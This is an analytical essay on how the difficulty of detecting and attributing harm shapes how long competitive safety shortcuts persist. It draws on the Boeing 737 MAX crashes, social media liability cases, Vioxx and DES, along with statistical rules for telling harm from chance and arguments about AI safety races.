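# How the detectability of harm decides how fast competitive safety shortcuts are corrected

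## Why would a harm that is hard to see let a safety shortcut survive?

A safety shortcut is a cut in testing, design or disclosure that a firm makes to be faster or cheaper than a rival. Some shortcuts end within months of the first deaths, while others last for decades. One explanation is that some harms are far easier to see and to trace to a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in March 2019, 135 days after one first crashed, through its emergency order *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). The first jury verdict on social media addiction came in March 2026, about two decades after Facebook and YouTube appeared.

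Those two spans do not start or stop at comparable points, so a fair comparison has to split the time up. The 135 days begin with a crash, when everybody already knew something had gone badly wrong, while the two decades begin with the product's launch. The grounding also stopped the flights. The Los Angeles jurors awarded $6 million to one young woman, which changed nothing in the apps, and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has since appealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

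### From release to correction

A signal is evidence strong enough that a competent observer would investigate the product as a cause of harm. It can fall well short of proof. The time-to-signal is the time from a product's release to the first signal, and the response time is the time from that signal to correction. The shortcut stays on the market for the sum of the two.

Correction means withdrawal, grounding, redesign, restriction or an effective warning, if it removes or sharply reduces the harm. A jury award does not meet that standard by itself. Meta's settlement with a group of US states in August 2026 comes closer. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), the company agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing like counts on minors' posts. Nobody can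 yet say whether those changes sharply reduce the harm.

The two delays have different remedies. Better monitoring could shorten a long time-to-signal. But where the signal came early and nothing happened, more monitoring would only add to the evidence people were already ignoring, and the remedy is somebody with the power and the motive to act.

The time-to-signal depends a good deal on the form of the harm. Acute harm is a distinct event that happens soon after the failure that causes it, such as a plane crashing minutes after take-off. Diffuse harm spreads thinly over many people or builds up over time, so no single case proves it. The two differ most in attribution, which means showing that a particular product, rather than something else, caused a harm. After a crash, investigators can work back from the wreckage and flight path. When an eighteen-year-old is depressed, the cause might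 be their phone, family, school or medical history.

Many harms fall between the easy to detect and the hard to detect. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it over heart attacks. A heart attack is easy to notice, but people who have never taken a painkiller have them too, so a doctor looking at one patient could not tell whether the drug had caused it.

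### Who can force a correction

Buyers, investors, courts and regulators can each make a firm stop taking a safety shortcut. Each has to observe something specific before acting, and what they need to observe varies among them.

Buyers have to be able to compare products. This is hard even when the harm is acute. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that consumers cannot directly evaluate the safety of aviation software, but they can at least read about crashes. When a product's harm is diffuse, a user would need to know how her life would have gone without it or with a rival's version, and she cannot find that out.

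For investors to react to a harm to users, they have to foresee that it will cost the firm money. Meta's shares fell by more than 7% on the day after the Los Angeles verdict, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but the timing fits, because the shares fell when investors could foresee a legal bill, years after people had begun to argue about the harm. An investor who believed the whole case against Instagram in 2020 would still have had no reason to sell if he thought nobody would ever make Meta pay.

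A court has to decide what caused a harm before it can hold a company liable for it. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, though not the only cause, while Meta argued that her troubles came from a turbulent home life (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). They also had to separate the harm done by design features such as endless feeds from the harm done by the posts in those feeds, because US law shields the companies from liability for what other people post. The jurors took nine days to decide, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) described as a sign of how hard it is to say how much of a young person's distress social media accounts for. Many suits never reach a verdict. The next two teenagers whose cases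 were due for trial settled or dropped their claims (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*), and a settlement pays the plaintiff without a ruling on the cause.

Regulators need grounds for an order. On 12 March 2019, two days after a second 737 MAX crashed, the FAA's acting head said that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to the Insurance Journal (2019). More than 40 other countries had already taken the aircraft out of service. The FAA grounded it the next day because wreckage from the second crash and refined satellite tracking now pointed to similarities between the two accidents. Under the statute, the agency had to find an emergency that required immediate action, but it did not have to establish the cause, and it grounded the fleet while it investigated whether the two crashes had a shared cause. That standard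 was lower than a court's, but the FAA still needed physical evidence to meet it, of a kind that a slow rise in teenage depression does not leave. Other regulators acted sooner on less evidence, so the response time depends partly on how much evidence a regulator chooses to wait for.

### Why a firm would underinvest in safety

Economists have a standard account of why a profit-seeking firm would make its products safe, which Askell and colleagues, then at OpenAI, summarise roughly as follows. Suppose a firm knows how safe its product is, and buyers can find out too, either before the sale or by seeing what harm the product does afterwards. If buyers prefer safer products and act on that preference, they will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. Selling a dangerous product also damages the firm's reputation and invites lawsuits and burdensome rules. A firm that expects to deal with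 the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has a selfish reason to spend money on safety.

If buyers cannot learn how often or how badly a product fails, a firm gets no reward for the expense of making it safer, and it will underinvest in safety. It will also underinvest if it misjudges the danger itself. When a harm is acute, buyers can learn from accidents, but only after somebody has been hurt. Askell and colleagues warn against relying on this "wait and see" approach where a failure could be irreversible or catastrophic. When a harm is diffuse, people still suffer it, but buyers find it almost as hard to learn from that experience as to judge the product's safety in advance.

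Delay weakens the incentive to avoid a shortcut even when a penalty is sure to come eventually. In an invented example, a shortcut saves a firm $10 million a year until correction, correction brings a single penalty of $100 million, and the firm discounts future money at 8% a year. If correction comes after one year, the firm saves about $9 million in today's money and pays about $93 million. If it comes after twenty years, the savings are worth $98 million and the penalty only $21 million. The shortcut becomes profitable once the delay reaches a little under eight years. If there is only an even chance that anybody will manage to attribute the harm to the firm, the expected penalty halves and the break-even point drops to a little over four years. This calculation leaves out that a penalty may grow with the number of people hurt, which would make the shortcut less attractive only if the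 firm expected that growth and cared about it.

Rivalry makes matters worse. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which coming first is worth more than coming second. A company that cuts its safety spending to gain speed improves its own expected place and worsens everybody else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. If they all cut, they finish in about the same places as before, with more dangerous products. This is a collective action problem, because every company would prefer that nobody cut safety spending but doesn't want to be the only one that refrains. The argument assumes that being early brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, in which case companies have less reason to hurry.

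Under Meta's settlement, the two-hour default limit for minors drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps. Meta's payments also rise if those companies join. NPR interpreted this as an attempt to reduce Meta's competitive disadvantage if its rivals do not join.

Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, yet they don't race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of their failures. That is probably right in general, but Vioxx came out of the same industry and shows that these mechanisms alone don't guarantee a quick correction when the harm is hard to tell apart from ordinary illness.

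Even full information for buyers would not solve the whole problem, because products also hurt people who never bought them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles for a brake fault that could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the car. A buyer who knew all about the fault might still undervalue the safety of pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. Economists call such harms negative externalities, and firms tend to spend too little on preventing them because other people suffer them.

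A harm can also be both an externality and diffuse. One of the paper's examples is a loss of trust in online sources as AI systems spread. The damage is complex, it affects nearly everyone, and it would be difficult to hold any one company strictly liable for it. Harm to future generations is even harder to correct, since they can't penalise anyone. Buyers don't correct shortcuts that cause harms like these, and most investors don't either, because they foresee no cost. That leaves courts and regulators, who have to find a cause or a ground for action in the cases where the evidence is poorest.

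### The attribution thesis

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that races to the bottom on safety are common in industrial history and stop once regulation forces companies to bear the costs of their own carelessness. They cite self-driving cars as an industry where such a race never got far. Waymo, which had a cautious reputation and the best safety record, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and the outcome was still undecided when they wrote. In aviation, companies that bring AI into aircraft have had to meet existing safety standards, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to regulators'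 power to penalise companies.

In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pushed its competitors to make their own feeds more dependent on recommendation algorithms. Market forces did not restrain them, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that one reason is the difficulty of attributing harm. Harm from a vehicle is relatively easy to trace to a product failure, and the company's reputation suffers at once, which helped to discipline aviation and self-driving car companies. For social media, attribution is "extremely hard", and even the research remains contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media.

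The thesis is plausible, but the evidence in the essay is slight. Four self-driving companies are a very small sample. Narayanan and Kapoor say they believe that safety caused the commercial success, but a correlation among four firms could have many causes, including money and engineering talent. They also name a second difference between transport and social media. Societies have had more than a century to develop standards for transport safety, and in the early decades of the car people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Comparing the two fields cannot separate the effect of this longer history from the effect of more visible harm, because transport has both advantages over social media.

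The essay's own list of historical races, which includes garment factories, steamboats, mines and early aviation, raises a harder problem. Factory fires, boiler explosions, mine disasters and plane crashes are about as visible as harm can be, and it was easy to tell which factory had burned. Yet by the essay's account, those industries raced to the bottom until regulation stopped them, so visible harm was not enough. At most, clear attribution makes correction quick where somebody already has the power to impose it. The thesis is worth testing in that weaker form, which predicts that among industries with working courts and regulators, shortcuts last longer when their harm is harder to trace.

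An alternative explanation is that people saw the harms early and ignored them. Huamani and Ortutay reported that the Los Angeles jurors found Meta and YouTube knew their platforms were dangerous, or likely to be dangerous, to minors. If such knowledge was common, most of the delay was in responding to the harms, and detecting them earlier would not have shortened it much.

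## How much harm must occur before it can be told from chance?

People can fairly be blamed for ignoring a harm only if they could have seen it. Some people will have heart attacks, become depressed or die in plane crashes with or without a given product, so the product's harm appears as extra cases. How soon the excess becomes visible depends on the background rate, the relative risk and the exposure. The background rate is how often the harm occurs without the product. The relative risk, R, is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users, so R = 2 means the product doubles the rate and R = 1.05 means it adds 5%. Exposure is the amount of use, which epidemiologists count in person-years (one person using the product for one year) and airlines count in flights. The background rate multiplied by the exposure gives E, the number of cases expected among users if the product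 does no harm.

### A rough rule

Suppose E is 100. The real count will rarely be exactly 100, even for a harmless product. If cases occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual size of a chance fluctuation, is the square root of E, or 10 here. Chance could easily produce a count of 108 but would hardly ever produce 150.

A product with relative risk R raises the average count from E to R × E, a surplus of (R − 1) × E. The surplus stands out by z standard deviations when (R − 1) × E = z × √E, which rearranges to:

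E = z² / (R − 1)²

Dividing this number by the cases expected per month among monitored users gives the time-to-signal.

A reasonable choice for z is 3. Chance alone pushes the count that high for about one harmless product in 700. At z = 2 the figure is about one in 44, and a regulator who watches thousands of combinations of products and illnesses can't investigate that many false alarms. With z = 3, a product that doubles the rate stands out after 9 expected cases, when the real count is about 18. One that raises the rate by 5% stands out only after 3,600. Because R − 1 is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of expected cases needed.

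The table below works this out for an illness that strikes 120 in 100,000 people each year, a rate within the range for hip fractures. *Bridging Differences in Outcomes of Pharmacoepidemiological Studies*, a paper from the drug-safety project PROTECT, gives that range as 80 to 200.

| Relative risk | Expected cases needed | Wait with 1 million monitored users | Wait with 10,000 monitored users |
|---|---|---|---|
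| 2 | 9 | 3 days | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 36 | 11 days | 3 years |
| 1.2 | 225 | 10 weeks | 19 years |
| 1.05 | 3,600 | 3 years | 300 years |

These waits give only about an even chance that the count will be high enough to reveal the harm, so anyone who wants to be fairly sure of catching it would need to wait longer. Researchers planning drug-safety studies often ask for an 80% chance, as *Population-based analysis of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug use among children* did. At z = 3, that raises the requirement to about 18 expected cases for a doubling and about 6,000 for a 5% increase.

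If the relative risk is held fixed, harms are easier to detect when the illness is common, because expected cases accumulate faster. But it is more natural to hold fixed the number of people the product hurts, and then the exposure needed rises in proportion to the background rate. Suppose the product causes 10 extra cases a year per 100,000 users. The PROTECT paper puts suicide at about 10 deaths per 100,000 people a year, so if the extra cases are suicides, the product doubles the rate and 90,000 person-years are enough to show it. The paper puts new cancers at 414 to 600. Against a background of 500, 10 extra cases raise the rate by only 2%, and detecting them takes 4.5 million person-years.

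### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes somebody knows the background rate, counts every case, and has removed any other difference between users and non-users. It also assumes the harm follows soon after use. Each of these assumptions often fails.

Background rates are hard to measure. *Characterising the background incidence rates of adverse events of special interest*, a study of health records from eight countries made for monitoring COVID-19 vaccines, found notable differences by age, sex and database, and reported that its confidence intervals could not reflect systematic errors. The rates also depend on how a new case is defined. In *Factors Influencing Background Incidence Rate Calculation*, researchers checked a patient's whole history, rather than a fixed window, to decide whether a case was the first. The measured rate of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, fell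 by 41%, and rates overall fell by 17%, a difference large enough to hide a 5% effect.

Harm is also often undercounted. Drug regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious adverse reactions go unreported. Suppose a drug doubles the rate of an illness, so that 18 users fall ill instead of 9. If nine in ten cases go unreported, the regulator receives about two reports, and a naive comparison with the 9 cases expected without the drug would make it look protective.

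If nobody knows the background rate, researchers have to estimate it from a group of non-users, whose own count also fluctuates. With k users for every non-user, the number of expected cases needed among the users becomes:

E = z² × (R + k) / (R − 1)²

When the two groups are the same size, k is 1. Detecting a doubling then requires 27 expected cases in each group instead of 9 in one, and detecting a 5% increase requires 7,380 in each.

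### Two crashes

The rule fails for a new airliner because the expected number of crashes is far below one. Before its grounding, the 737 MAX crashed about thirty times as often as the industry average. For a relative risk of 30, the rule gives about 0.01 as the expected number of crashes needed to tell the harm from chance. With counts this small, the probabilities have to be calculated directly from the Poisson distribution.

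The odds that the 737 MAX's two fatal crashes happened by chance depend on how many flights it had made. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2021) gives the aircraft a rate of 7.12 fatal hull losses per million departures. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond repair. The MAX had two fatal hull losses, which implies about 281,000 departures, nearly all before the grounding. The Seattle television station KING 5 used a much higher figure of 650,000 flights.

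The airline association IATA (2019) counted 11 fatal accidents in 46.1 million flights across the industry in 2018, or 0.24 per million. Claims Journal (2020) reported a consulting firm's figure of 0.18 per million for large passenger aircraft in 2019. Boeing's figure for the previous generation of the 737 was 0.09 fatal hull losses per million departures. At these normal rates, the expected number of fatal crashes in the MAX's flights up to March 2019 was between 0.03 and 0.16, depending on the rate and flight count used.

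A round figure of 0.1 expected crashes is therefore fairly favorable to the aircraft. It gives a 90.5% probability of no crash, 9.0% of exactly one, and about 0.5% of two or more. The probability of two or more is about 0.03% under the lowest estimate of expected crashes and about 1.1% under the highest, so two crashes were strong evidence against the aircraft under any of these estimates.

One crash was not enough to distinguish a faulty aircraft from bad luck. An ordinary aircraft would have had nearly a one-in-ten chance of at least one crash over the same amount of flying. Commercial jets had 39 fatal accidents between 2011 and 2020 by Boeing's count, about four a year, and each had to involve some model. People also single out a model after it crashes, which makes the coincidence look more remarkable than it is. If twenty sound models each flew enough to have 0.1 expected crashes, there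 would be a 9% chance that at least one model would crash two or more times.

A single crash may be only weak evidence that an aircraft model is defective, as an invented example shows. Suppose that one new model in a hundred has a defect that makes it crash twenty times as often as normal, and that a new model has flown enough for 0.1 crashes to be expected at the normal rate. If it has crashed once, the probability that it has the defect rises from 1% to about 3%. If it has crashed twice, the probability rises to about 38%. That is more than enough reason to investigate, though on the crash count alone the model is still more likely to be free of the defect.

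Investigators need fewer crashes to rule out chance when they know the mechanism, because it gives them a reason to expect another crash. Both Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved faulty data from the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. Two unrelated accidents would be unlikely to share that detail. Knowing how the aircraft could fail also made it possible to estimate the danger after one crash, when the crash count alone was too small to support an estimate. In December 2018, when only one MAX had crashed, an FAA analysis estimated that a fleet of 4,800 would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if no improvements were made, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

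### Rare illnesses and common ones

Background rates vary more among the harms caused by drugs than among those caused by aircraft. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It was withdrawn there in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to missing or severely shortened limbs in newborns. These defects were otherwise almost unknown, so a doctor who saw several cases had good reason to look for a common cause. The drug still stayed on sale for about four years. A rare defect stands out only when somebody compares cases, and a doctor who saw just one could easily have blamed heredity.

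Clapp recounts on the public health blog *The Pump Handle* that doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour. They continued for years after a 1953 clinical trial found no benefit. Between 1966 and 1969, doctors in Boston diagnosed clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a rare vaginal cancer, in patients aged 15 to 22, although almost everyone who gets vaginal cancer is much older.

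UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* reports that one patient's mother mentioned taking DES during pregnancy and wondered whether it had anything to do with her daughter's illness. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and his colleagues then compared eight patients with 32 young women who did not have the cancer. In their results, published in 1971, seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES and none of the 32 other mothers had. *The DES saga* says that one of the 32 had. With either count, the probability of so lopsided a split would be below one in 100,000 if DES had nothing to do with the cancer.

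Eight patients were enough to tell the harm from chance because the background rate of the cancer was close to zero. The risk to those exposed was only about 1 in 1,000 from birth to age 34, according to *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989). If the drug had instead caused a common cancer in the same number of women, the extra patients would not have stood out, and nobody would have thought to question their mothers.

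Three decades passed between the first DES prescriptions and the discovery of the harm, but for much of that time there were few tumours to find, even with perfect monitoring. *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987) reports that the daughters were diagnosed between the ages of 7 and 35, mostly between 14 and 22. Once the Boston cases appeared, it took about five years to recognise the cause. The delay in detecting the harm therefore came mainly from the long wait before illness, rather than from the difficulty of recognising its cause. If a product quickly causes a common illness, recognising the cause may be the only obstacle.

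Vioxx (rofecoxib) was closer to that case. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, point out that doctors may be especially slow to blame a medicine for a heart attack when the patient is taking it for a disease that itself raises the risk. Vioxx went on sale in 1999, but the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions received its first report of a heart attack in someone taking it only in the last quarter of 2003. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually held, 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the manufacturer withdrew the drug but were reported only afterwards, once doctors had been told what to suspect.

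*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide for drug-safety researchers, concludes that spontaneous reports work well for rare illnesses that are usually caused by drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Databases of health records are better for heart disease and cancer, which are common anyway, because they record the illness whether or not the doctor suspected a drug.

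### When more data does not help

Large databases solve the problem of chance but not confounding, which arises when a drug's users differ from non-users in some other way that affects the harm. Suppose a medical condition doubles the risk of a heart attack, and 26% of the drug's users have it compared with 20% of non-users. The users will then have a 5% higher rate of heart attacks even if the drug is harmless. If the percentages are reversed, the difference will roughly cancel a real 5% increase caused by the drug.

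Collecting more data reduces the percentage error due to chance but not the error due to confounding. With 3,600 expected cases, the usual chance fluctuation is 60 cases, or 1.7%. With 360,000, it is 600 cases, or 0.17%. If confounding distorts the count by 5% in both databases, a harmless drug would appear harmful by thirty standard deviations in the larger one, and the extra data would make a false conclusion look certain.

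Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but they can rarely be sure that they have measured everything relevant to within 5%. Two standard analyses of Vioxx give an idea of the size of the problem. Moslemzadeh and colleagues ran both on the same British health records from 1999 to 2004. The first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and estimated that current use of the drug raised the rate of these events by 18% (95% confidence interval 8% to 29%). The second compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, and estimated an increase of 83% (53% to 118%). This second method removes the effect of anything about a patient that stays constant, although rising prescriptions over the period could bias its result upwards.

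The two intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap, and most of it must come from the choice of method. Both methods found harm, so the disagreement matters less for whether Vioxx was dangerous than for how dangerous it was. If the true increase in risk had been 5%, a much smaller disagreement would have made it unclear whether Vioxx raised or lowered the risk.

Confounding is much less likely to explain a large effect. To make the risk appear doubled, the medical condition in the example above would have to affect every user and no non-user. Doctors gave DES to women who had bled during pregnancy or miscarried before, and those problems might themselves have contributed to their daughters' cancer. But some mothers in the comparison group had also bled or miscarried without taking DES, and their daughters did not have the cancer. To explain the result, another cause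 would have needed a link to the cancer about as strong as that of DES, and researchers would have found such a strong link hard to overlook.

The standard remedy for confounding is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the product, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Such trials exposed the danger of Vioxx, but they too need enough cases to distinguish harm from chance. To detect a 5% increase at z = 3, a trial with two equal groups would need more than 7,000 expected cases in each. For an illness that strikes 120 people in 100,000 a year, that means following about six million people in each group for a year.

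### When almost everybody uses the product

All these methods compare users with people who use the product less or not at all. When nearly everybody uses it, the comparison group shrinks. With equal groups, detecting a 5% increase takes about 14,800 expected cases in total. If 95% of people are users, k is 19 and the total rises to about 76,000. A whole country's health records could still contain that many cases of a common illness.

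The greater difficulty is that the remaining 5% probably differ from users in other ways. If almost every teenager has a social media account, those without one may have strict parents, little money, few friends or a serious illness, and any of these could affect their mental health more than social media does. Confounding tends to get worse as a product spreads, because the people who still don't use it are more unusual.

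A product may also affect people who don't use it. A teenager who stays off an app still goes to school with people who use it, and if her friends arrange their social lives there, she may be lonelier than she would have been before the app existed. Comparing her with her friends measures the effect of one person leaving the app while everyone else stays. The comparison could show no difference even if the app had made all of them worse off.

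Researchers can instead compare the same population before and after the product arrived, but much else changes in a country over ten years, and a national trend is a single observation however many people contribute to it. Comparing places that got the product at different times is more informative, if it arrived gradually enough and somebody measured the harm in each place at the time. A firm that releases a product everywhere at once makes this comparison impossible too, and nobody can collect the missing measurements later.

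## Why was the 737 MAX grounded after the second crash and not the first?

Investigators could find out what was wrong with the 737 MAX without a comparison group. Little more than a week after the first crash, they had linked it to false readings from one sensor, and the FAA had decided that Boeing would have to change the aircraft's software. The FAA still let the 737 MAX fly for another four months, until a second one crashed.

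### The race with Airbus

In December 2010, Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Boeing's competing aircraft, the 737, dated from 1967. In January 2011, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead.

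American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. In the spring of 2011, its chief executive phoned Boeing's chief executive to warn him that the airline was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits that call with changing Boeing's plans. On 20 July, American announced an order for 260 aircraft from the A320 family, half of them the re-engined neo version. It also committed to 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following month. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. By the time the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, airlines had ordered more than 3,600.

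Boeing put new engines on an old design, as Airbus had done, and this was not in itself a safety shortcut. The trouble came from a related selling point, that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without time in a flight simulator. The FAA grades this kind of training from Level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full simulator or an aircraft. Boeing aimed for Level B at most, which pilots can complete with lectures or a computer course. In a 2013 email about risks to the programme, the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, set a limit of 16 hours of such training. He was worried, among other things, about a change to the autopilot that followed from new flight-control software.

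### How one sensor could push the nose down

That software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing added it because the 737 sits close to the ground, so the larger engines had to go further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), thrust from engines in this position tended to push the nose up further. If the angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In a test manoeuvre that the FAA requires, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly. Engineers considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so Boeing turned to software. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

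A false reading could start the same process when nothing was wrong:

1. One of the two angle-of-attack sensors gives a reading that is far too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, so it did not compare the reading with the other.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser for up to 10 seconds, and the nose drops.
3. The pilots stop and reverse the movement with their electric trim switches. Five seconds after they release the switches, MCAS can start again.
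4. The cycle repeats until the pilots flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric power.

Boeing relied on pilots to respond quickly, using their existing checklist for a "runaway stabiliser". Federal guidelines assumed that they would react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA or the airlines. A real crew would also face several alarms at once, including a shaking control column. An alert should have shown that the two sensors disagreed, but a software fault had disabled it on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the first crash.

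Boeing employees had raised these weaknesses before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015, an engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor. In June 2016, another employee asked what would happen if the sensor gave a faulty reading, and a colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down at once. That same month, an engineer wrote that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually have the stabiliser badly out of position, but he did not consider this a safety issue. Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the design, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

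Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe it. According to the minutes, if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They agreed to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

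Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described the system to the FAA, using its name and saying that it was new. The committee's report, written by staff of the Democratic majority, concedes that the FAA knew about MCAS but objects to how Boeing presented it. A joint review by aviation authorities similarly found that the information had reached disconnected groups inside the FAA in fragments, which made its implications hard to recognise.

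There is strong evidence that commercial pressure led Boeing to play down MCAS, because its employees wrote down their reasons. There is weaker evidence that commercial pressure led Boeing to make MCAS rely on a single sensor. Every MAX already carried two, so Boeing would have saved little on equipment by using only one. An engineering mistake that nobody caught may explain the decision at least as well as a deliberate saving, though a tight schedule makes mistakes harder to catch.

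### The first crash

The MAX carried its first paying passengers in May 2017. Seventeen months later, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The flight was a near miss, a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. The captain recorded the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches. With a full account, the next crew would have known how to save the aircraft.

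That crew took off from Jakarta the next morning, 29 October 2018, as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times as they tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Divers recovered the flight data recorder within days, and Indonesian investigators soon linked the crash to false angle-of-attack data. On 6 November, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and directed pilots to the existing runaway stabiliser checklist. The FAA issued a similar emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, and an FAA manager had removed the only reference to it from the agency's draft.

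Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA in 2019, later defended the omission, saying that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, telling the committee that a false reading produced quite different warnings from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, so pilots would be slower to realise which checklist they needed. Boeing did explain MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for more information.

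### The decision to keep flying

On 3 December, the FAA completed the analysis that projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if MCAS was not fixed, even with the emergency directive in force. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that the analysis became public only a year later, at a House hearing. The House committee puts the fleet's life at 30 years and some press accounts put it at 45, so the projection amounts to a fatal crash every two or three years.

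The estimate of 15 crashes was for the life of an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying, and the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. Spread evenly, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,000 to 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, if 400 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, the chance of another crash would be about 2%. The FAA may have thought that low enough to wait, though a 2% chance of killing a planeload of people is not small when the alternative is to stop flying one model for a few months.

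The estimate also depended on how pilots would respond. The FAA assumed that only one in 100 would fail to react properly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before July would be nearly 20%. At the time of the estimate, two crews were known to have faced the problem. One had crashed, and the other had needed help from a third pilot. The sample was very small, and investigators heard about these crews only because one crashed, but it did not support a 99% success rate. Neither did the simulator result, which Boeing had not disclosed. Indonesian investigators also concluded in their final report that Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

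Dickson argued at the House hearing that the emergency directive had been enough to let the aircraft keep flying, Aerospace America reported. Boeing pointed out that the FAA had agreed with it about this, according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*. Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause at the time. But in later written answers, he said the agency had already decided in early November to require a design change to address MCAS. By then it had identified enough of the cause to know what needed fixing, but it misjudged how safely pilots could manage in the meantime.

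Officials could also blame the first crash on poor maintenance and reporting at the airline. The European Union had banned Lion Air from its airports between 2007 and 2016. The mechanic who replaced the sensor supplied photographs of the work that turned out to show a different aircraft, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had left the most useful fact out of their report. In February 2019, FAA officials described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". Even if poor maintenance caused the sensor fault, it did not explain why a faulty sensor was enough to bring down the aircraft.

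Boeing kept delivering the MAX between the two crashes, adding nearly 150 to the fleet. In January, it proposed that pilots receive only Level A training on MCAS. It also maintained that the MCAS-related differences between the MAX and the previous 737 did not affect flight safety. A draft FAA review in February found that Boeing had complied with the rules.

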